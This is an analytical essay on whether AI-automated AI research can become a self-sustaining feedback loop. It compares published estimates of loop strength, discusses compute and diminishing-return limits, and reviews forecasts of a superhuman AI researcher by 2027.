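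*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in each sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop does. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so its result does not contradict a low loop strength today.

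Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for adding the economic loops to the core loop but do not calibrate it. A rough calibration shows why the choice of economy matters. If the core loop is 0.56, two-thirds of research spending goes to chips, and we ignore the effects of data, the total passes 1 when one more index point raises the money available for chips by about 4 percent.

That is far out of reach for the world economy, but not for a single AI company. Executives in one cited survey expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years, which is about 0.02 percent per point. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled every year, which is 6 to 7 percent per point if better models caused all of the growth.

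Better models caused only part of the revenue growth, since new customers also discover existing models. The formula also assumes that more money buys proportionally more chips. That can hold for one company, but if all of them buy more at once, prices rise, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. The feedback loop through revenue can therefore be strong but slow.

### The sceptical case and the forecasts for 2027

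Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. His main evidence comes from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as in 2025 and engineers shipped about 7 times as much code, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

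Replacing the fourfold gain in the calibration with a 1.6-fold gain gives a loop strength of 0.19, which is within his range. So he and Cunningham and colleagues may differ mainly over what to count as research output. The number of experiments is a cautious measure because it depends on how many chips researchers have and misses any improvement in what they choose to test. The comparison with 2025 also covers less time than the 16-point change in the index, which makes the gain per point look smaller than it was.

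Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that argument for at least one company. The Noahpinion essay also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which would mean β is above zero. Every model in this debate already assumes that, and the dispute is over whether the feedback is larger than β.

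The AI Futures Project reached the opposite conclusion from the sceptics. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's report as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, such an acceleration had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it.

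These dates depend less on the loop than one might expect. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending the trend in staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2-fold.

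In August the same group had tried extrapolating the coding speed-up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated how quickly the speed-up minus one doubles, so that a speed-up rising from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling, and their dates hardly moved. The large revision in November therefore came mostly from one new observation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

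The table puts the estimates on a common scale, on which 1 is the threshold.

| Source | Estimate | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | People with AI's help |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | People with AI's help |
| Tadepalli | 0.99 (0.44–2.21) | AI, on a growing share of tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | AI alone |
| Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | AI alone |

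The estimates rise with the amount of research AI does. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when AI can replace researchers, which none of these numbers measures. If it can, the remaining disagreement is about r, and the ranges for r overlap heavily.

### Whether computing power breaks the loop

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well labour can replace experimental compute conflict, so they do not settle whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. Training compute may be a separate limit. Gundlach and colleagues, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case where better algorithms are useless without larger runs, even a large number of automated researchers would soon run out of useful improvements on a fixed stock of chips.

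Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much they would find.

METR measured the returns to spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, which gives some direct evidence on what happens when a company simply runs AI for longer. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars, so at that stage more agent time could not replace better agents. The curve, published in July 2026, comes from a single run, and newer models may get further.

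Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This shifts the question from the supply of chips back to the pace of automation, since an AI that designs experiments that need less computing power also eases the chip shortage.

### Whether the gains run out

The loop strength can change over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, improving that process can at most double overall efficiency. At first, a 1 percent gain in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once the process is ten times as efficient, a further 1 percent gain adds only 0.09 percent. A loop strength that began well above 1 would by then be far below 1.

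Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than others. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. In Burtsev's model, amplification also ends as research nears the limits of an approach, but a new architecture can move those limits.

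A spurt could still be large enough to matter. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits acceleration. Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching a singularity, and that a singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. If every new model needs a training run of several months, a singularity cannot happen, however large each improvement is. Burtsev finds a similar limit on how fast a small lead can be amplified. If each round takes six months and multiplies the lead by 1.5, the lead grows at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds.

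Measuring only one company may also understate the loop's strength. In Burtsev's model, companies that learn from one another can accelerate together even if none could do so alone. If two similar companies each have an internal loop strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has a loop strength of 1.1.

### Whether the gains stay in tasks that are easy to check

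AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Naam expects superhuman AI in formal mathematics and parts of programming but doubts that this ability will extend to research in general. At OpenAI, AI working alone succeeded 80 percent of the time only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggested that a similar model could handle tasks of about four hours. He also cites Anthropic's figures, in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

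The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has suddenly become good at, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains, so he expects AI to improve just as suddenly at AI research. The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making code run faster, where a test takes seconds. It is weaker for new architectures, because testing one with a large training run is expensive, while running a proof checker costs almost nothing.

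Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration involves only the AI capabilities that help to improve algorithms. If success at those is mostly easy to check, AI research could keep accelerating while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew much more slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. The narrow progress could also spread to other abilities, for instance if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.
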